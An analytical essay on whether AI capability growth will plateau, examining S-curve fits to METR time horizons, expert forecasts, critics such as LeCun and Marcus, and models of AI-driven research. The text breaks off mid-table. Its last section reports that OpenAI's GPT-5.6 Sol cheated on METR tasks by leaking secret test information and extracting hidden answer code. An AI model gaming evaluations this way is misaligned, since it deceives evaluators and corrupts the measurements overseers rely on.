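Here x is time, σ is the logistic function, and α, the gap between one inflection and the next, is at least 2. A method far below its ceiling grows by a factor of e in each unit of time, and a method well past its inflection barely grows. Early on, all k methods are growing, so f grows like e^(kx). Each inflection then removes one method from the growth. Between the start and the last inflection, f is roughly

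exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

which means that the growth rate falls steadily from k towards zero. After the last inflection, f lies between 1/4 and 1, so it can at most quadruple, however long one waits. With three methods, f doubles about every 0.23 units of time at first, then every 0.35, then every 0.69, and then it flattens.

The theorem is correct, but it fits the history of AI poorly. In a pure product of S-curves, growth on a logarithmic scale can only slow down, whereas METR's doubling time shortened from about seven months to about four. Growth can speed up in the model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data, because the "1 +" in its formula keeps the reasoning factor at 1 until reasoning appears, after which the factor climbs. The theorem omits that term. It also fixes the number of methods in advance, so it assumes the plateau after the last one. The theorem does show that a long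 run of nearly exponential growth can come entirely from methods that each stop producing gains, so a forecaster cannot infer from past growth how many methods are left.

Ge and colleagues then compare how closely five models match METR's horizons. The third column below shows the square root of each error, which is a typical miss in minutes.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical miss | What the fit minimised |
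|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes | Squared error in minutes |
| Base times reasoning, both S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes | Error in predicting task results |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes | Squared error in the logarithm |
| Base times reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 minutes | Error in predicting task results |
| Base times reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes | Error in predicting task results |

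The single S-curve has by far the best score in the table, but it was the only model fitted to optimize that score. The last row shows that the score provides little evidence about the shape of progress. The model in that row becomes a plain exponential when γ2 is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's curve almost exactly. Its error is eight times larger because it was fitted to a different objective.

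Ge and colleagues admit most of this, including that the comparison is unfair, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that they tested every model on the data they fitted it to. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they are not making a rigorous forecast of their own. They aimed to show that existing forecasts are fragile, and they ask others to check the competing models against new data as it arrives.

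### What later models did to the curves

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the ceiling of the single S-curve can be estimated from its value on the inflection date, 6 June 2025. That value was a little below the curve's value for GPT-5, which came out in August with a horizon of 137 minutes. Half the ceiling was therefore about two hours, and the ceiling about four hours. Even if GPT-5 accounted for all of the fit's error, the ceiling could not be much above five hours.

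Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the newest model in the fit. Sarma and colleagues report that METR measured Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours in December 2025, so a model had probably passed the ceiling two months before the paper appeared. METR then measured horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and that spring at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

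This comparison is imperfect because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and the same adjustment would raise a four-hour ceiling to about six hours. Horizon estimates can also be off by a factor of two, so Opus 4.6's result alone wouldn't show that the ceiling had been passed. Mythos Preview's result comes close to showing it, and its 80% horizon, which doesn't depend on METR's few very long tasks, supports the same conclusion. If 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a six-hour ceiling allows an 80% horizon of at most 60 to 90 minutes. Mythos Preview's was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

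The two-component model did slightly better. Ge and colleagues found that it tracked METR's long-term exponential trend, which doubles every seven months, until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. METR's trend reaches 167 hours in mid-2029, but in mid-2026 it stands at a little over four hours, or between six and seven on the new tasks. Opus 4.6 had already passed that level in February. The reasoning factor could at most double after its inflection in June 2026, so if base ability had nearly finished rising, the model's final ceiling would be around 13 hours on the new tasks. Mythos Preview is above that too, but by less than the possible measurement error. The model's clearest failure is therefore that it predicted slower progress than occurred, as METR's seven-month trend also did.

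These results refute an S-curve with a ceiling of four or six hours, but not the idea that each method has a ceiling, because anyone can refit the curve with a higher one. Someone who moves the ceiling after every new model has predicted nothing, so a plateau forecast is worth arguing about only if it specifies a level and a date, as the forecast by Ge and colleagues did.

The claim that base ability has levelled off is also doubtful. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published a record in November 2026 of how its pretraining had improved over time. The company measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and suggested using it to track the pace of AI development. Better text prediction need not produce a proportionally longer time horizon, so base ability as the paper's model defines it could still have slowed. But the paper inferred that slowdown from a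 handful of time horizons and never measured pretraining.

No plateau is visible in the broader measures either. The ECI was still rising at its post-2024 pace in Epoch AI's data to September 2026, three months after the supposed inflection in reasoning. METR's old tasks were too short for the best models, so its measurements are of little use for those months. A plateau that began in autumn 2026 would not yet be visible in either measure.

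Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, the 80,000 Hours essay in which Todd set out his four drivers, observes that new drivers of progress have come along every couple of years. Todd found in October 2026 that the original four were all still working. If breakthroughs arrived at random, once every two years on average, a gap of four years or more would follow about one in seven of them, so a plateau of that length would be unusual but not astonishing. This assumes that breakthroughs keep coming at the same rate, whereas a sceptic expects them to get harder to find.

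### The argument for a new paradigm

Some researchers think that improving language models will never be enough to reach AGI, because the models lack an ability it requires. Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three types and divide one of them in two. The types differ mainly on whether deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, can reach AGI as it stands.

| Position | View of present methods | Implied date |
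|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Sufficient, with small improvements along the way | AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Still improving with scale, but in need of specific new architectures | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Subject to fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | May advance quickly, but businesses will be slow to use the results | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

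Only the most sceptical members of the paradigm-shift camp clearly predict a plateau. Members who expect AGI sooner can expect benchmark scores to keep rising while AI still lacks an ability it needs for AGI, so a linear rise in ECI doesn't refute their view. Economic sceptics needn't expect AI progress itself to slow.

Sarma and colleagues also describe a stronger version of the sceptical position, in which present systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the architecture that would. Human researchers would then have to make the breakthrough unaided, and automating the rest of AI research would not bring it much closer. They cite failures on problems unlike the training data and inconsistent reasoning over several steps as evidence of fundamental limits, but the study they rely on dates from 2024, before reasoning models were in wide use. They propose testing whether models from training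 runs costing $10 billion or more do well on new kinds of task, rather than just scoring higher on familiar ones.

#### LeCun and world models

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the missing ability is a world model, an internal model of how the physical world behaves that a system can use to predict the results of its actions and to plan. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at a start-up called AMI. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns by observing the world and predicting abstract descriptions of it, whereas a language model predicts the next piece of text.

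LeCun supports this with a calculation reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word) at about three bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. That is almost all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in that time the optic nerve has carried about 115 terabytes to the brain, at about two megabytes a second. A small child has taken in as much data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

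The arithmetic is correct, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next, so bytes are a poor measure of what the child learns. People blind from birth reason as well as anyone else without this visual data, though they learn about the physical world through touch, sound and movement. The argument also applies only to learning from text, and developers already use reinforcement learning to train models to solve problems.

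LeCun's better evidence is what machines still can't do. In Seoul in October 2026, he pointed out that nobody had built a robot that can do a task without being trained for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere without human help, while a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. In the same speech, which IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) relays from The Korea Herald, he granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable, but argued that most of the real world is much harder to predict than language.

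This is a serious gap, but most of it lies outside AGI if AGI is defined by cognitive work. A system could do the work of lawyers, programmers and accountants without being able to drive. LeCun's evidence counts against AGI in this sense only if office work also depends on the missing world model, and results from 2026 make that less likely. Mythos Preview completed about half of the software tasks that take a professional two working days. It probably could not have done so without something that functions as planning, at least in software, even though language models are supposed to lack that capacity.

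Sarma and colleagues quote LeCun in 2024 as expecting human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates. If world models succeed on that schedule, the plateau could be short, or there might be none because other methods keep progress going.

#### Marcus and symbolic reasoning

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks language models are unreliable because they lack explicit, rule-governed reasoning. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his complaint that models make things up even when developers instruct them not to. He proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods such as logic and ordinary computer code. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he argues that pure language models will not reach AGI.

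Marcus is right that reliability still lags. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was at most a fifth of its 50% horizon, and the ratio was about the same for models in 2025. An AI system that completes two-day tasks half the time and morning-long tasks four times out of five is still far from a dependable employee. But the two horizons have grown at about the same rate, so the gap isn't evidence of a plateau. Marcus also predicted, in an interview with Communications of the ACM, that language models would have limited commercial potential if such errors weren't eliminated. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion, so any such limit is higher than he seems to have expected.

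The best evidence for his remedy, and also against a plateau, is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof with Claude and published it on 20 November 2026. It ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished a series of independent technical checks a week later, and the main ones succeeded, according to Inc. Russia. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not yet recognised it. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, thezvi reports.

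Pairing a neural network that proposes arguments with a symbolic program that checks them is very close to what Marcus recommends. He says AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, and he gives Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code as an example. He also counts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning system for predicting protein shapes, as neurosymbolic. If he is right, he can claim credit for the idea, but the missing ingredient is already in use, so the need for it is no longer a reason to expect progress to stop.

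The proof is also evidence against the claim that language models can't make creative leaps, which Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has defended. The stronger sceptical position depends on that claim. How strong the evidence is depends on how Alpoge and Claude divided the work, and on whether mathematicians find new ideas in the proof or an enormous search through known ones. Mathematics is also the field in which a computer can check answers most completely. There is nothing like Lean to catch the mistakes in a marketing strategy, for example. Sceptics can therefore still argue that progress will flatten where checking is hard, which now seems easier to defend than the claim that language models have reached their limit in general.

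### A median date of 2050

People often cite late expert forecasts as evidence for a plateau. The best-known recent forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

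The "if" matters. Multiplying the two forecasts gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the year by which AGI is as likely as not is closer to 2057. (This is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

The definition is also very demanding. The system must be on sale, and it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. A single occupation in which AI fell short would delay the date, even if AI already matched skilled people at most cognitive work. The forecast is also for when most panellists will agree that such a system exists, which could be well after it does. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises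 another question to the same panel that also asked about other panellists' views, though a commenter there notes that researchers often use such questions to get more honest answers.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a December 2024 successor to the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which had found a 69-year gap between two definitions. In the newer survey, the median date was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for the automation of every occupation, still 56 years apart. The median for high-level machine intelligence had been 2059 in the 2022 round, so it moved 17 years earlier in about two years. The 1,580 respondents probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its sample.

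A late forecast date for AGI does not by itself imply a plateau. Capability can rise at a constant rate and still not reach the threshold until 2050. It can also reach the threshold early, while prices, regulation or slow recognition delay the event that forecasters were asked to predict. Finding out whether forecasters expect a plateau requires their predictions for the years before that date.

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel seem to expect a slowdown. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, but gave only an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so these forecasts imply that the doubling time would lengthen to between two and a half and just over three years. The superforecasters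 expected a milder slowdown, with 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and an even chance of eight hours by 2028.

Probably few panellists worked out what their answers implied, and some may have hedged because they were unsure about METR's measurements rather than about AI. Still, this forecast is much more specific than a date for AGI, and the early evidence is against it. METR published Mythos Preview's score of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Reaching eight hours from there would take less than one and a half doublings, or about six months at the pace since 2023.

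## The case for a plateau followed by acceleration

Some people who expect a plateau also expect it to end. LeCun, for example, is already building what he thinks will replace language models. A forecaster who agrees might expect AI capabilities to level off below AGI for some years and then improve faster than before. For that to happen, one cause would have to stop progress and another would have to restart it.

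### Two curves added together

Suppose each method follows its own S-curve, and total capability (in ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon) is the sum of the curves. If each curve has a time scale s (the inverse of the steepness k) of half a year, a method climbs from 10% to 90% of its height in 4.4 × s, or about 2.2 years. If a new method has the same height and time scale, the old method reaches 90% of its height 1.1 years after its midpoint, and the new one reaches 10% of its height 1.1 years before its midpoint. The flat stretch between these two points therefore lasts 2.2 years less than the time between the midpoints.

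| Years between midpoints | Flat stretch | Slowest rate between the midpoints, as a share of the fastest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 78% |
| 3 | 0.8 years | 36% |
| 4 | 1.8 years | 14% |
| 5 | 2.8 years | 5% |

If the midpoints were two years apart, the total would be hard to distinguish from a straight line in noisy data, but at five years apart the plateau would be obvious. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes technology as a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, that together produce constant exponential growth. This growth is smooth only if each new method arrives before the previous one flattens. Ge and colleagues likewise conclude that exponential growth in AI will end without new breakthroughs.

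Acceleration also requires the new method's curve to be taller or steeper than the old one's. If the two curves have the same height and steepness, progress after the plateau is only as fast as it was before, and the lost years are never made up. Suppose a straight line is drawn through the old method's climb from 10% to 90% of its height and extended forward. After a flat stretch of 2.8 years, the new method's curve must be about 1.9 times as tall as the old one's for total progress to be back on that line when the new method reaches 90%.

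### Airspeed and reasoning models

The airspeed record, which Alexander uses in Astral Codex Ten to illustrate a trend that stopped, also shows that a trend can speed up after slowing. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* reports that the record rose by an average of 26 km/h a year until 1955, and by 208 km/h a year from then until 1965. One flight in March 1956, by the British Fairey Delta 2, raised the record by as much as 19 years of growth at the earlier rate had. Dividing the official records into shorter periods reveals two flat stretches that can't be seen in these averages.

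| Period | Record at start and end, km/h | Gain per year, km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1934, propellers | 275 to 709 | 30 |
| 1934–1939, propellers | 709 to 755 | 10 |
| 1939–1948, change to jets | 755 to 1,080 | 35 |
| 1948–1952, jets just below the speed of sound | 1,080 to 1,124 | 11 |
| 1952–1955, first supersonic records | 1,124 to 1,323 | 72 |
| 1955–1965, faster jets | 1,323 to 3,332 | 207 |
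| 1965–1976, the last gains | 3,332 to 3,530 | 18 |

Both flat stretches, in the late 1930s and from 1948 to 1952, lasted between four and five years. Only the later one led to clearly faster progress. After 1939 the record rose slightly faster than before in km/h, but more slowly in percentage terms.

The official list was also late to show that each plateau could be passed. A German rocket plane secretly reached 1,004 km/h in October 1941, four years before the first jet record. The American Bell X-1, also a rocket plane, secretly reached 1,434 km/h in November 1947, less than a year before the official record stalled. An AI company could also get past a plateau months before public benchmarks showed it.

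The 1976 record still stands, so the third plateau has lasted 50 years. A faster method existed before it began. The X-15 rocket plane flew at 7,274 km/h in 1967, but it did not qualify for the record because another aircraft had to carry it aloft. Airspeed is therefore a precedent for a plateau followed by acceleration, but also for a plateau that lasts decades after someone has found a faster method.

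The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is a closer precedent but a weaker one, because the plateau before it is doubtful. Epoch AI cautions that several changes came within a few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, so "reasoning" is partly a label for all of them. In the 14 months to May 2024, the best ECI score still rose at about 5.6 points a year, which is slow but not flat. The 80% time horizon looks more like a plateau. One reading, in the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, is that it stagnated after GPT-4, then rose quickly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning. On the ECI, which is a broader measure, 2024 resembles two S-curves whose midpoints are about two years apart.

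Progress may plateau on only one measure, as it did with computer chips. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) describes how processors' clock speed and their performance on a single sequence of instructions have levelled off. But the number of transistors kept rising because manufacturers put more cores on each chip.

### Seven frictions

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, lists frictions that might slow AI progress between AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI). The paper describes ASI as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Nearly all of these frictions could also appear before AGI.

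| Friction | Why progress might stall | What might relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Good training data grows too slowly | Simulations, data that AI generates, methods that learn from less |
| Money and natural resources | Investment, chips and energy cannot keep growing fast enough | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, construction |
| Limits of neural networks | Large pretrained networks may be unable to reach AGI | Additions to present methods, or a replacement |
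| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort once the easy ones are gone | AI that makes research more efficient |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones | Learning from raw data and interaction, or many systems working together |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can grade general ability quickly and reliably enough, especially above human level | Tests that AI helps to write and mark |
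| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to limits on AI | Economic pressure and international rivalry |

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the abstraction barrier with a thought experiment. A language model trained on as much text as today's models seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity if that text included only science known before Newton. They do not claim to know which frictions would stop progress for years and which would only slow it.

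### A new method

A new method might get past the data wall, the limits of neural networks or the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues expect fundamentally new methods to emerge once current ones reach their ceiling, and think researchers may then pursue them more intensely. If so, a plateau would make researchers more likely to find a method that ends it.

By then, researchers may have fewer alternatives to turn to. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They counted a noun as an idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that level. The number of living ideas followed an S-curve after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the deep-learning era, and again after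 the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling on the number of living ideas, but the number later fell below that ceiling, by a little after AlexNet and by a lot after the Transformer. Of the 919,000 moves they recorded between branches of computer science, 54% were into AI. They argue that when a field converges on one method, it uses up the variety of ideas that the next method must come from.

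Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, and their number doesn't track what AI can do. The count was already starting to bend downwards again after 2022, while capability rose faster than before. Lu and colleagues say they have too few years of data on language models to draw a firm conclusion. They also found that neither publication patterns nor peer reviews reliably identify the research that will start the next cycle, so a count of papers is unlikely to give much warning.

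The length of the wait would depend on how new the method has to be. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the discoveries that led to present models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning in 2024. AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the human brain is one, and probably deep learning too. If AGI needs only another advance like the last three, the gaps between them suggest a wait of two to five years. If it needs something as basic as deep learning, the precedent is the 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010. The list was easier to draw up in hindsight, though, and recent advances may look more important now than they will in 2050.

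People disagree about how much warning a new method would give. The essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) predicts that superintelligence will come from a different, brain-like kind of AI. It estimates that once such a system does anything impressive, only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate it from superintelligence. It bases this estimate on the claims that intelligence has a fairly simple core and that a brain-like system missing an essential part will do nothing that language models can't already do.

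A commenter on the essay argues that researchers would first have a weaker and much less efficient version, which they would run in huge data centres and perhaps combine with language models. Progress would then accelerate gradually rather than jump. The commenter estimates from the record of Go programs that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. Another reader objects that a copied steam engine may not work at all until the last piece is in place.

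The gradual view seems more likely for a method that large companies develop, because they have good reason to test early versions at scale. Reasoning models fit this pattern, since o1-preview appeared in September 2024 and the gains continued for at least a year. The most useful early sign of acceleration would be a new kind of system that still scores below the best models but learns from far less data, or improves much faster with more computing power.

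### AI that does the research

Even if the best AI stops improving, people can run more copies of it. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold every year. After a 2.8-year plateau, the same money would buy nearly 50 times as many AI researchers. By comparison, they cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many human researchers as in the 1970s. Extra copies help less if they all lack an ability that discovery requires, or if they must wait for slow experiments.

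Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how this feedback could change the shape of progress. Capability x is 0 today and 1 at the frontier, the most that present methods can achieve. Without feedback,

dx/dt = r(1 − x)²

where r sets the pace, and progress slows as x approaches the frontier. The time needed to reach a level x is x/(r(1 − x)). Burtsev places AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8, so they take 1/r and 4/r years. He chooses r = 1/24 per year to put AGI in 2050, in line with expert surveys, and the model then puts ASI 96 years away. The fourfold gap follows from where he placed the thresholds. If ASI were at 0.9, it would take nine times as long as AGI.

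Feedback multiplies the pace by an amount that depends on how capable AI was half a year earlier. Its strength relative to the growing difficulty of research is

R = χa/σ

The term *a* measures how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, and χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system. The last term, σ, measures how quickly research gets harder and equals 2/(1 − x) in this model. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds of development if R is above 1, but its effects fade if R is below 1.

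| Feedback strength a | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

The years in the table are results, except for the 24 in the first row. Burtsev assumed the values of a, the half-year delay, both thresholds and a χ that rises from one half towards 1. He notes that nobody has directly measured a. With a = 3, R exceeds 1 only while x is between about 0.11 and 0.30 and peaks at about 1.06, but feedback still brings AGI forward by 11 years.

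None of these paths has a plateau before AGI, because Burtsev puts AGI only halfway to the frontier. A plateau before AGI would require AGI to lie beyond the frontier. Progress would then nearly stop as x approached 1, and R would fall towards zero, so AI research using the same methods could not end the plateau. A breakthrough in methods that moved the frontier outwards could end it. If the frontier doubled when x was 0.9, Burtsev's formulas imply that progress without feedback would immediately become 30 times faster, and R would rise elevenfold. In this model, AI's help with research would therefore make the acceleration after the breakthrough much stronger.

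Fast progress alone would not show that self-amplification had begun. More money or more researchers raise r but leave R unchanged, and R can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. Companies that learn from one another can also form a self-amplifying system even if none would alone. Burtsev recommends measuring whether each gain in AI's research ability does more to produce the next gain than the previous one did.

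Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a later period. It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability F runs from 0 to 1 over this range and grows according to

dF/dt = θ × 10^F × √C

where C is the computing power spent on research and θ is a constant. Gan assumes that C doubles every six months, that research becomes ten times as productive over the range, and that the whole range takes 18 months. The last figure is a judgment from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

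The model then gives about 15 months for the first half of the range and three for the second. Its assumptions largely determine this split. If C stayed constant and the total was still 18 months, the halves would take about 14 and four months. The halfway point is a value on Gan's index that corresponds to no known ECI score or time horizon.

Gan's main scenario includes no plateau, but his paper is about what happens if countries agree to one. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so research restarts at a faster pace. A two-year pause at the start would multiply computing power by 16 and the pace of research by four, and the formula gives about six and a half months for the whole range instead of 18 months. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a pause from 2035 to 2040, once AI matches top human experts, which is after AGI. A pause before AGI would produce a plateau followed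 by acceleration without any breakthrough, if companies kept adding chips.

### More chips or more power

The end of a plateau would probably be easiest to predict if the cause were a shortage of chips or electricity, because factories and power stations take years to build. Burtsev considers a case in which the software for AGI is ready but only 75% of the computing power it needs exists. If supply grows at his assumed rate of about 28% a year, the shortage delays AGI by about 14 months.

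During such a shortage, small models should keep improving and the cost of reaching a given score should keep falling, while the largest models stall for lack of hardware. If small models stalled too, something besides the shortage would probably be slowing progress. New hardware would let the largest models quickly catch up with what better software had made possible, but progress would then return to the speed of software research unless AI was also speeding up that research. More chips may also help less than expected. Genewein and colleagues warn that moving data between chips and memory can become the limit, so that a larger cluster spends more of its time waiting for data.

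### Forecasters who expect this shape

Few forecasters seem to predict a plateau followed by acceleration, though several come close. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, from about tenfold a year to nearer its earlier rate of threefold, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing power. It also described an acceleration, in which time horizons of about six months in early 2028 would let companies do research twice as fast. But this would require the current pace to last through 2027, so the slowdown and the acceleration belong to different scenarios.

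*Foom & Doom 1* comes closer, since it expects language models to fall short and another kind of AI to advance very quickly. It estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. The same writer's earlier post, *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, has a later note that calls "plateau" a poor choice of word. A chess engine would plateau at 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, but only because it couldn't answer the trivia.

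The clearest forecast of this kind is *A Bear Case*, a LessWrong post from March 2025. It predicts that language models will be useful tools by the 2030s but will not become AGI. It also predicts that someone will then find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and that by default everyone will die within a year. Its guess is that the missing insights will take five to 15 years, which would mean a long flat phase followed by a very short fast one.

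Some of the post's near-term predictions now look wrong. It called language models terrible at staying on course through long, complicated work, but Mythos Preview completes about half of METR's two-day tasks. It also predicted that longer reasoning would not solve mathematics, and said that if mathematics were solved, the rest of the forecast might be invalid. Genewein and colleagues list AI results such as a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. These results fall well short of solving mathematics, but they are more than the post led readers to expect. The post remains hard to refute with ECI or time horizons, because it predicted "meaningless benchmark jumps" during the flat phase. It predicted a plateau in general intelligence, which it said benchmarks fail to capture, so both measures could keep rising until the new approach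 arrived.

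## What the measurements can and cannot show

Even a plateau in the time horizon itself could stay hidden for more than a year, because an S-curve begins almost exactly like an exponential and METR's measurements of the best models are rough.

### How late an S-curve becomes visible

Every logistic curve has a matching exponential, which it follows closely while it is far below its ceiling L. In the notation used earlier, that exponential is

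E = L × exp(k(t − t0))

Writing the logistic curve in terms of E gives

y = E × L/(L + E)

so y/L, the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, is E/(L + E). The fraction by which the logistic curve falls short of the exponential is (E − y)/E, which also comes to E/(L + E). The two fractions are therefore always equal. A curve that has reached 10% of its ceiling is 10% below its exponential, and a curve at half its ceiling is 50% below.

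When the horizon reaches 16 hours, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours is 16% below the corresponding exponential, which would be at 19 hours. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the shortfall is 1.6%. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is too wide to distinguish these cases. The exponential would have been above the top of that interval only if the ceiling were below about 23 hours.

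The table shows how the shortfall grows, assuming that the horizon doubles every 129 days while it is far below the ceiling.

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential, as a multiple of the actual horizon | Delay behind the exponential | Time since 16 hours, if the ceiling is 100 hours | Time since 16 hours, if the ceiling is 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.2 | 1 month | 0 | 15 months |
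| 30% | 1.4 | 2 months | 5 months | 20 months |
| 50% (inflection point) | 2 | 4 months | 10 months | 25 months |
| 80% | 5 | 10 months | 19 months | 34 months |
| 90% | 10 | 14 months | 24 months | 39 months |

If later measurements are as uncertain as the one for Mythos Preview, the exponential curve will stay within the uncertainty interval until the horizon reaches about 71% of its ceiling. With a 100-hour ceiling, that happens about 16 months after the horizon passes 16 hours, and more than five months after the inflection point. With a 1,000-hour ceiling, it happens 31 months after the horizon passes 16 hours.

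In practice, people would probably notice the slowdown even later. Nobody knows the matching exponential in advance, so forecasters estimate it from the data. If those data already include the start of the bend, the estimate hides part of the shortfall. Testing more models averages out random errors, but all the models attempt the same tasks, so a mistake in the human times for the longest tasks affects every recent model.

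The doubling time is no better as a warning. If the horizon had a 100-hour ceiling, its doubling time would have lengthened from 129 days to 154 by the time the horizon reached 16 hours. Changing only the start of the fit from 2023 to 2024 moved METR's January estimate by more than that, from 131 days to 89.

### One task more or less

On most benchmarks, scores visibly level off as the best models approach the maximum. On MMLU, an exam in general knowledge, the best models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR's benchmark instead becomes less precise. Once a model can solve some of the hardest tasks, the data do little to limit how long its time horizon might be, and the confidence interval widens dramatically.

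The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, which he remembered as about 14.5 hours, to eight or 20 hours. At the recent pace of progress, going from eight to 20 hours would take more than five months.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part. METR can instead estimate how long a task would take, but if it overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two, it would overestimate the best models' horizons by up to the same factor.

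The tasks may also make AI look weaker than it is. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR researcher in early 2026, cites agents that had built a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. The researcher doubted that METR could create similar software tasks that would stay hard enough to measure the best agents through the end of the year.

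### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

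| How METR scores the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
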